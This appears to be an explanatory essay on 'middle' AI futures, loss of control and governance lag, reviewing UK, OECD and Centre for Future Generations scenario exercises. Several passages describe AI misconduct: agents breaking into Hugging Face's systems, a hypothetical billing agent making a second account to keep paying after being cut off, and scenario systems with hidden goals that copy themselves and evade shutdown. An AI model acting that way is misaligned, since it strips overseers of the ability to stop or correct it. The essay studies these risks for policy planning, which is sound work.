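# Middle AI futures: how progress and disruption could coexist, and what governance must achieve before control is lost

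## What a middle AI future is, and what losing control would mean

A middle AI future is one in which artificial intelligence has large effects, good and bad, without producing utopia or catastrophe. In such a future, AI might speed up medicine and science while putting people out of work and making cyberattacks cheaper, but people could still change course. The topic belongs to AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. A specific governance measure, such as a mandatory audit, is called a policy lever.

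There is no settled vocabulary for this middle ground. In *A Medium Scenario*, an imagined timeline, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) sort futures into low, medium and high, terms they acknowledge are not standard. In a low scenario, new AI has little effect. In a medium one, AI has large effects but stays short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a high one, superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. Their boundary between medium and high depends on how capable AI becomes, whereas a middle future depends on how things turn out for people. The two will usually coincide. But AI well short of superintelligence could still help someone cause a catastrophe, and a world in which superintelligent systems stay under firm human direction and ordinary politics continues would fit none of the three categories.

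Nor does "middle" mean mild. A decade of mass unemployment would count, so long as societies could still respond to it.

### The systems in question

The AI discussed here is general-purpose, meaning that one model can write, translate, program and analyse images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies.

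An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search the web, write a program, run it and email the result. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, distinguishes agents, which work independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, could change the speed of everything else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

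In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

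*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a state in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel, made up of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, wrote the brief after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online AI platform. The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous, because it could mean that people have lost control only when all three abilities are gone, or as soon as any one of them is. On the second reading, an agent that ignores its instructions already qualifies, even if its operator can switch it off immediately.

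Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has wording close to the panel's. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records, the Code describes the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues' much stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. Whether the problem already exists depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared the EU's definition with the one in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which required "no clear path to regaining control", and concluded that products already on the market might plausibly meet the EU's definition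 but could hardly meet the report's.

The playbook therefore grades losses by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the playbook's three degrees. A deviation does little harm and people can easily end it. A bounded loss of control does severe harm, but people can still end it. A strict loss of control is both severe and persistent. Grading is more useful here than a yes-or-no definition because a middle future could contain many deviations and even some bounded losses, but a strict loss would end it.

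Losses of control also differ in how they happen. In a sudden loss, a system does something its operators try and fail to stop. For example, an AI agent that pays a small firm's bills might start paying invoices that nobody approved. The owner might then cancel the agent's password, only for the payments to continue through a second account the agent had created earlier.

In a gradual loss of control, people stop overriding a system that they formally control. For example, a bank might use a program to score loan applications and let a loan officer overturn any score. In the first year, the officer overturns one in ten. But each override takes half an hour of paperwork, the program is usually right, and colleagues who accept its scores get through more files. Three years later, the officer can still overturn scores but never does, and could no longer judge an application unaided.

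The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a related distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Researchers have focused mostly on active loss that nobody intended.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The bank's loan officer can still intervene, but is no longer good at sensing and deciding when to do so. On this account, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and this can happen with systems far below superintelligence. Control is also relative to a person or group, so the bank's managers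 may be getting what they want from the program while its applicants are not.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve human interests fairly well partly because they cannot run without human workers, consumers and taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour income is about 60%. If AI replaces much of that labour, economies and states depend less on people. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to competitors that hand decisions to AI, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. In the milder version of this scenario, people stay wealthy in absolute terms and growth figures remain excellent, but people's influence over the economy shrinks. To people living through it, this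 outcome might look much like a middle future.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would not let this happen so quietly. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in such accounts only reinforce the danger, and that the accounts leave out the political mobilisation, open conflict and reversals one would expect along the way. This is a fair objection to any account in which control is lost smoothly and everywhere. It has less force against the mechanism at the bank, where the loan officer has little to protest about on any particular day.

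The evidence on loss of control is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, that might make an AI system seek power and resist correction. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, above all that results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. They do not mean that the risk is improbable. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it may already be out of date, and it leaves out passive loss, which includes cases like the loan officer's. On its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel states that it takes no view on the probability or timing of a severe loss.

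Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the whole framing. They argue that the panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions, and so neglected the failure of corporate oversight, for which well-tested liability rules exist. Both failures could have occurred together, but their objection shows that an organization can have the technical means to stop a system without having anyone in a position to use them. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that an AI system must stop or change. The bank has a working override but very little institutional control, mostly because there is too little time to decide.

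### Why governance lags

Governance lag is the delay between a change in AI capabilities and an adequate response by institutions. The worry long predates today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society could easily change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The dilemma arises because wide use reveals a technology's harms but also creates the investments, habits and interest groups that obstruct change.

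Collingridge still thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. He gave more weight to remaining able to act on harms late than to predicting them well.

Legal scholars later added that law itself is slow. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology is accelerating while legislatures are deadlocked, regulation is becoming rigid and courts move slowly, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. By 2018 Marchant was calling this "the pacing problem" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). (In current AI debates, "pacing" alone means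 deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safeguards can catch up.) Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, treats Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem as roughly the same idea. They overlap, but passing laws faster would solve only Marchant's problem, because legislators would still not know which laws to pass.

With AI, the lag appears in several places at once. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that besides governments being slow, safety research trails capabilities and technical standards take years to write. One international standard on AI risk management took four to five years. In *AI explained*, Dickinson (2026) reports that the UN panel's preliminary work similarly found that safety rules are struggling to keep pace.

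The historical record is more encouraging than the theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules often came late and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but they succeeded because they already understood the basic mechanism, the flow of pollutants from burning fuel. The possible failures in nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, competent operators and layers of backup made control easier.

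The same article identifies three harder cases: newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three. It shares one favourable feature with reactors, because only a small number of companies train frontier models, but releasing the weights removes that advantage. Catching up late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article makes this caveat about nature, but it applies at least as strongly to a strict loss of control.

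Bengio and colleagues describe a modern version of Collingridge's problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Early action looks riskier in their version than in Collingridge's, because bad rules can become as hard to remove as bad technologies.

### Scenarios and forecasts

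Planners need a way to prepare for harms that nobody can fully know early. A forecast gives an event a probability or a date, and the forecaster's record can later show how accurate those forecasts were. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should have happened. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans, without claiming that this future is the likely one. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, for example, expect to be wrong about details and quite possibly about larger matters, and offer their timeline as a way to spot threats worth preparing for. Planners have used scenarios for decades, and *Polyscene* (2026) cites a 1985 article on the method by Pierre Wack in the *Harvard Business Review*.

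Planners build scenarios from critical uncertainties, factors that are highly important and highly uncertain. The speed of AI progress is an obvious one. Suppose one adviser tells a health ministry that there is a 5% chance of a sharp acceleration by 2030, and another puts it at 50%. The ministry has no good way to settle the dispute and cannot wait for them to agree, but it can still work out how its hospitals would cope under slow, steady and fast progress. It can then pay first for whatever helps in every case, perhaps the hospitals' ability to run for a week without AI systems.

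*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, plans have to cover the range of possibilities, not just the most likely forecast. It also finds that threats vary about as much within a class as between classes, so a single plan for "an AI cyberattack" would be too narrow. Forecasts are still useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using them to structure scenarios, and choosing in advance observable events that would force planners to revise their assumptions. For instance, plans that assume slow progress would need rewriting if AI systems completed multiweek software projects on their own or automated more than half of AI research.

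Scenarios can also mislead, because a vivid story easily feels probable. Ten stories that end in disaster are not evidence of how likely disaster is. Stories about the future may also change it. Jedlička cites Robert Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could similarly influence voters, investors and governments well before the technology itself does.

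Three questions about middle futures therefore need evidence as well as stories. Can a middle future last, or is it only a stage toward something much better or much worse? Which policies matter during it, given that action is easiest when people know least? How would anyone know that governance is falling behind, if a gradual loss of control can leave every formal power in place?

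## Scenario exercises by governments and policy institutes

The AI scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science are especially useful for studying middle futures because the office scores each one on the same scales, so readers can compare them. The office, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, prepared a first set for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and issued a revised set in June 2026.

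### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started from five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

Some of the 32 combinations make no sense, so the team tested each outcome against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations. For example, if the experts had agreed that people would never rely heavily on AI that had barely improved, that would have removed eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still have gone either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, according to the Government Office for Science's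 revised scenario set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

A future could therefore be included even if no one thought it likely. The office also left out "largely benign" futures, so all five original futures are troubled. It did this partly because most of its experts thought good outcomes would need government action, and the scenarios include no new action by the UK government.

The scenarios leave out UK policy so that ministries can use them to work out which policies are needed. If a scenario already contained a national retraining scheme, for example, a ministry could not use it to find out whether the country needed one.

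The office drew three "low regret" aims from the first set: reducing bias in AI models, spreading AI skills, and building international collaboration. "Low regret" means they should help whichever future arrives. The revised report has no such list. It gives departments methods for testing policies and leaves the choice of policies to them.

### Six scores for each future

In the revision, the Government Office for Science made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job loss. The office describes reworking its earlier scenarios rather than sifting through all 64 combinations of extremes that six uncertainties would give. Four of the five futures have a predecessor in the first set. The office added the other, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

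Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. High access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open-weight models are about as good as closed ones. High security means AI systems act as intended and stay within human control, and malfunctions and malicious use do less harm. Displacement is high when AI mostly replaces workers and low when it mostly helps them.

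| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These are the scores in the main narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

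The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office considered plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use.

The scores record assumptions rather than measurements, as two changes between the sets show. The office raised the adoption score from 3 in the predecessor of Transformation Economy to 5 in the current version, because so much job loss would require a great many firms to use AI. It lowered the safety score from 4 in the predecessor of Take-Off to 1 in Take-Off itself, largely because it had merged the predecessor with another scenario about unpredictable AI. Both changes make the scenarios more coherent, but neither came from new data about how safe AI will be or how many firms will adopt it.

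### The three middle futures

Slow Burn and Take-Off are the two extremes of the five scenarios. In Slow Burn, AI adds little to economic growth, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff in a few sectors. In Take-Off, the leading AI system runs critical systems, has acquired hidden goals during training and resists human control. The US and China are too focused on racing each other to examine it closely. The three scenarios in between combine large gains with serious disruption.

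In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Small firms can adapt the open models cheaply, and prices stay low. Countries depend less on American companies, but Chinese systems become the default in most of the world outside the US and Europe. Productivity rises considerably. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. These workers generally find other jobs, but often at much lower pay.

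Openness also makes safeguards easy to remove. Criminals and states use AI to run hacking campaigns lasting weeks, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems. The office describes rogue systems that coordinate many copies of themselves, accumulate resources and evade shutdown. This is at least a bounded loss of control, and the narrative includes no account of how anyone ends it. These problems arise even though Open Frontier ties for the lowest capability score in the set. Slower progress at the frontier is therefore not enough to make a future safe if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences.

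Augmented Growth is the most favourable of the five scenarios. AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Most firms use it to produce more rather than to cut staff. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow as they last did in the 2000s, and AI-driven diagnosis and treatment improve health care. The EU and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems.

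Even this future has many problems. Only some countries comply with the international standards, and others are increasingly suspected of quietly evading them. Shortages of electricity and data centres force organisations to ration AI. Many workers lose skills they no longer practise, and some cannot do their jobs when the AI fails.

In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable, but most users rely on leading systems from two American companies. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely. Unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, many of them at lower wages. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up.

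Science and health care still advance dramatically. But people who have lost income spend less, and much of the profit from AI leaves Britain, which cancels almost all the growth the country might have expected. Tax revenue from wages falls just as welfare spending rises. Large protests break out, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics. This is a bleak middle future in which governments could still act.

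### Same capability, different outcomes

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, and the office describes their AI systems in nearly identical words. One scores 5 for cooperation and 2 for job displacement, while the other scores 1 and 4. These scores alone don't show that international cooperation protects jobs.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion. The two futures differ on five of the six scores, including access, adoption and security, so even if they were real countries, nobody could tell from the pair which differences mattered. They are also hypothetical, and job displacement is itself one of the scores, so the low job losses in Augmented Growth are an assumption of the scenario rather than a result of it.

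The same applies to the scenarios' economics. In Augmented Growth, the office assumes that AI spreads at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s and reaches about half of businesses. In Transformation Economy, it assumes that AI spreads at an unprecedented pace and is used by a majority. Its evidence annex also assumes that global safety standards require higher levels of cooperation. Cooperation may well improve security, but the scenarios assume this from the start, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

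The details of the stories also complicate the simple reading. In Augmented Growth, people keep their jobs partly because of law and social expectations, but also because a shortage of computing power limits further automation. A government trying to increase growth would normally try to end that shortage. Governments cooperate after a series of accidents and malicious attacks frightens them into acting. Transformation Economy reaches a security score only one point lower with almost no cooperation, mainly through technical research.

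The exercise is also not quite as free of UK policy as the office intends. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, so the shared standards in Augmented Growth would presumably need British agreement. Apart from this, the scenarios don't compare either future with and without a particular British policy, so they cannot show what such a policy would achieve.

The two scenarios show only that the office and its experts could write coherent accounts in which similar AI accompanies either stable employment or recession-level unemployment. A ministry that watches only AI capability could prepare for the wrong outcome. The office adds that even if capability is high, adoption might be much lower than its scenarios assume if laws, costs or habits get in the way.

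The comparison also helps a government separate what it can change from what it cannot. Britain cannot decide how many American companies survive at the frontier, but its ministers can influence energy prices and planning restrictions. In Transformation Economy, these hold back British data centres, so firms buy computing power from elsewhere in Europe and the profits leave Britain. Economic modelling is needed to estimate whether cheaper electricity would keep enough money in the country to matter. The office says modelling is under way for some of these uncertainties.

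### Losing influence in a "generally safe" economy

The office describes the AI systems in Transformation Economy as "generally safe", and they score 4 for security. They do roughly what their operators want, but people still lose influence over decisions, and the narrative is detailed enough to show how.

Errors become rare, so managers trust the systems. An AI system also costs much less than an employee doing the same work. Firms built around AI take business from slower rivals, which then accept legal risks they would once have avoided. Soon agents carry out entire projects. Across the economy, managers oversee teams of these agents and keep final approval over major strategic decisions, but like the loan officer at the bank, they override AI "less and less".

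The security score cannot capture the change because it measures whether AI systems obey people, not whether people still give meaningful instructions. For example, a system can be obedient even if its manager approves every proposal in thirty seconds. None of the other five scores measures human influence either. Adoption comes closest, since it includes how much autonomy people grant to AI, but a firm that delegates routine work and debates all other decisions thoroughly could also score high.

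Better security may even speed up the process. In its annex, the office reasons that people will give secure systems more access and autonomy, and will supervise them less. This is plausible, and it creates a problem for safety policy because each improvement in reliability gives people less reason to check the systems.

The other scenarios show different points along the same path. In Augmented Growth, people remain "in the loop" for most tasks, meaning they keep real oversight of what AI does, but the skills they would need to question it are weakening. In Take-Off, people almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand, which gives a system with hidden goals more room to pursue them. This habit does little harm while the systems are safe but becomes dangerous if they stop being safe. The office allows for such a change in its outlook for Transformation Economy, where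 full automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems far more capable than people. It also expects people to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure.

This is a mechanism that a department could look for, not evidence that override rates will fall. The office asks its readers to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they were approaching. For instance, a benefits agency could record how often its staff overrule AI recommendations, and include some deliberately wrong ones to see whether anyone notices.

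### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has taken a narrower approach. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) consider only how capable AI becomes. They reviewed the technical literature up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and had a wider expert group review the drafts. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

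To make these concrete, they extrapolated time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, in this case 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In software engineering, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Doubling keeps its current pace | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last |
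| Software task, mid-2030 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Web navigation task, mid-2030 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Historical parallel | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Moore's law in computer chips | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Small changes in the assumed pace lead to enormous differences by 2030. The gap between two days and 24 days comes from the 30% alone. (The stalling figure for software dated quickly, as the Government Office for Science already cites 12 hours for February 2026.)

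The middle cases are "slows" and "continues". If progress slows, AI systems are good assistants for well-defined jobs that take a person hours or days, but people have to define those jobs, supply the context and review important decisions. If progress continues, AI can complete many month-long professional projects on a computer, with people setting the general direction and limits. Robots still struggle in both cases. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI", in which systems are creative and good at checking their own reasoning but cannot reliably learn anything new on the job.

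When asked what they expected by 2030, the interviewed experts described levels of performance that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. This is the closest any of these exercises comes to a likelihood estimate, but it is only a rough indication. The sample was only nine people, they had low confidence in their predictions, and all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios.

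The paper advises governments only to consider the full range of scenarios when making policy. It cannot offer much more because it has no scores for jobs, ownership or cooperation. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would both fit inside its "continues" scenario, so an employment minister who knew that progress would continue would still not know whether to expect rising wages or mass unemployment.

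The experts regarded the amount of human involvement in AI work as a design choice as well as a technical matter. If they are right, whether people stay in the loop depends on both what companies and regulators decide and how good the AI is.

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give similar ranges for AI progress through 2030, but their agreement adds little evidence because they were not produced independently. According to the OECD's web page for the paper, it contributed to the report. People who wrote the report also advised on the paper, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, was among the nine experts interviewed for the paper.

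### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that writes largely for European policymakers, also combined uncertainties, but more of them. According to CFG's account of the method, the team listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed both relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

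CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is, though CFG acknowledges that it did not define these dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position on them is approximate.

Both methods depend heavily on judgement about which combinations are believable, and the two teams judged differently. CFG dropped job loss from its core list because it considered job loss mostly a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. The Government Office for Science made it a separate uncertainty, and that choice creates most of the contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. CFG also ruled out an arms race between the US and China unless AI was already greatly accelerating AI research. In Open Frontier, however, cyberwarfare between states drives escalation even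 though AI progress is slow.

CFG chose its scenarios for relevance as well as plausibility. It left out the case in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. This is sensible for a planning exercise, but it biases the scenarios against open models.

The middle futures here are called Plateau and Big AI. In Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data and investment dries up. In one ending, "A bright winter", AI is cheap and useful, and it changes slowly enough for most people to adapt. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a last enormous training run succeeds after all. A fictional company then publishes the weights of an equally capable agent, and within months a group removes its safeguards. Ransomware attacks hit retailers, logistics networks and local governments.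 The endings diverge at first because of a technical result that no policymaker controls, although governments make matters worse by ignoring warnings.

In Big AI, a handful of American companies dominate. AI agents do office work for hours at a time but still need human guidance. In "The agent economy", economic growth is modest and many office workers face hard times, while some governments try job guarantees and taxes on agents. In the "Silicon blackmail" ending, the companies have become so important that they can threaten to leave Europe when the EU enforces its laws. The AI systems mostly do what their owners want, but elected governments have lost control to the companies.

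Three of these four endings include a ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computation). In "Decentralised mayhem", the US, the EU and China pass such laws after the attacks, when copies are already everywhere. In "The agent economy", the US imposes the ban in 2027, but Europe keeps supporting open models and has a competitive company of its own, so customers can switch. In "Silicon blackmail", the US order extends to other countries and blocks cloud providers from hosting the training of such models. Europe has no adequate substitute, and the dominant companies strengthen their position.

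Together, these scenarios suggest that restricting open-weight models works best when it happens early and customers have another supplier. CFG wrote those conditions into the stories, so this is a hypothesis to investigate, but governments can still use it to identify what else they would need in place before passing such a law.

CFG also includes a future called Diplomacy, in which an alarming safety test and a later incident lead governments to restrain AI together. By 2032 there is either a global licensing system, which makes AI safe but favours a few licensed firms, or a pause that great powers no longer trust. As in Augmented Growth, serious cooperation begins only after something goes wrong. The fact that two teams assume this doesn't prove it, but it should worry anyone whose plan depends on cooperation. An incident would have to be serious enough to change governments' minds without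 leaving them unable to act.

CFG's main policy conclusion is that societies need resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, information and public institutions. It also wants better safeguards for AI systems that people can no longer easily supervise, and warns Europe in particular about depending on those who control chips, data centres and models. Another takeaway is that futures without major disruption are "unlikely". The scenarios cannot support this claim about probability, which rests on the separate argument that existing AI would change work and culture even if progress stopped.

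### Testing policies against several futures

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways of using its scenarios. A department can choose a future it wants and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. It can run a proposed policy through all five futures and see where it fails. Or it can introduce a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that everyone expected to work.

The UK's health department has adapted the scenarios. It treated highly capable AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it refined through interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. It reasoned that the health service needs to know how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether it will exist. Assuming advanced AI will exist may turn out to be right, but it is a forecast. A hospital that depends on an AI start-up would learn nothing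 from those three scenarios about the market correction in Slow Burn, in which many start-ups collapse.

Testing policies against all the scenarios shows which futures they depend on. A scheme to retrain office workers should do well in Augmented Growth, where many new roles appear. In Open Frontier it might help people find work, though often not at their old salary. In Transformation Economy, where only half of displaced workers find any job, retraining would mostly change who gets the vacancies, and the government would be paying for it out of shrinking tax revenue. The scheme may still be worth having, but a government that relied on it alone would be counting on Augmented Growth, perhaps without realizing it.

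Scenario exercises are good at finding policies that help in several futures, such as a requirement that essential public services be able to run for a time without AI. In Open Frontier, this requirement protects against cyberattacks and outages. In Augmented Growth, it preserves skills that staff are losing. In Transformation Economy, it gives the government a fallback if a foreign supplier or its government restricts access. It might not save anyone in Take-Off, and the money could be largely wasted in Slow Burn. Still, it is useful in more futures than retraining is, and for different reasons in each, so it does not depend on a single guess about what will go wrong.

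Scenarios are much less helpful when a policy is valuable in one future and harmful in another, as with limits on open-weight models. In Open Frontier, early limits could keep dangerous tools away from criminals. In Transformation Economy, where open models lag about 18 months behind, the same limits would strengthen two companies that already have too much power. To choose, a government would have to judge how likely each future is and how much harm it would do, and the scenarios include neither estimate. A government can't settle the question by being cautious either, because nobody can recall published weights, and competitors driven out of business by the limits may not come back once the limits are lifted.

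## Arguments over whether a middle future can last

Scenario exercises don't show which future is likelier, but several writers have argued about this directly. Some think a middle future could last for decades. Others think AI would cut it short by improving itself, or that people would slowly lose their influence without any AI seizing power. These writers disagree mostly about causes, but also a surprising amount about what is already happening.

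### The case for decades

The best-known case that a middle future can last is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to transform work over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

They divide the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products on them, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is the slowest. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrification of factories. Owners at first simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators,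 which did not work well. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, which let them reorganise the whole building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people. Narayanan thinks this stage has not really started for AI, even in software engineering.

The underlying premise is that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, rather than when developers build it. If so, faster progress in the laboratory need not lead to faster change outside it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore conclude that a disappointing new model does not support their view, nor does a breakthrough count against it.

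Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is separate, and they note that readers can accept one without the other. Alignment means giving an AI system aims that match what people want. Control means limiting what the system can do, whatever its aims are. An operator might audit a system before release, monitor it in use and give it access only to what its task requires. They think control without alignment is possible and not particularly hard. They give the example of phishing, where the best protection against fraudulent emails comes from spam filters and browser warnings, not from a model that refuses to write emails.

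Slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip organisational change. They rely here on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Software that automatically finds security flaws on a scale no human could match has been freely available for years, and it became a core tool for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions on models to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

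They also admit that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government has handled poorly. If the government doesn't improve, they expect it to fall back on restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. They call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", so by their account a middle future will last only if people work to sustain it.

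### What adoption figures can settle

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes almost all of this. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), starts with adoption.

The two sides have reached opposite conclusions about AI use among doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year. Both figures date from around 2024, and they presumably differ because of who answered and what counted as clinical use.

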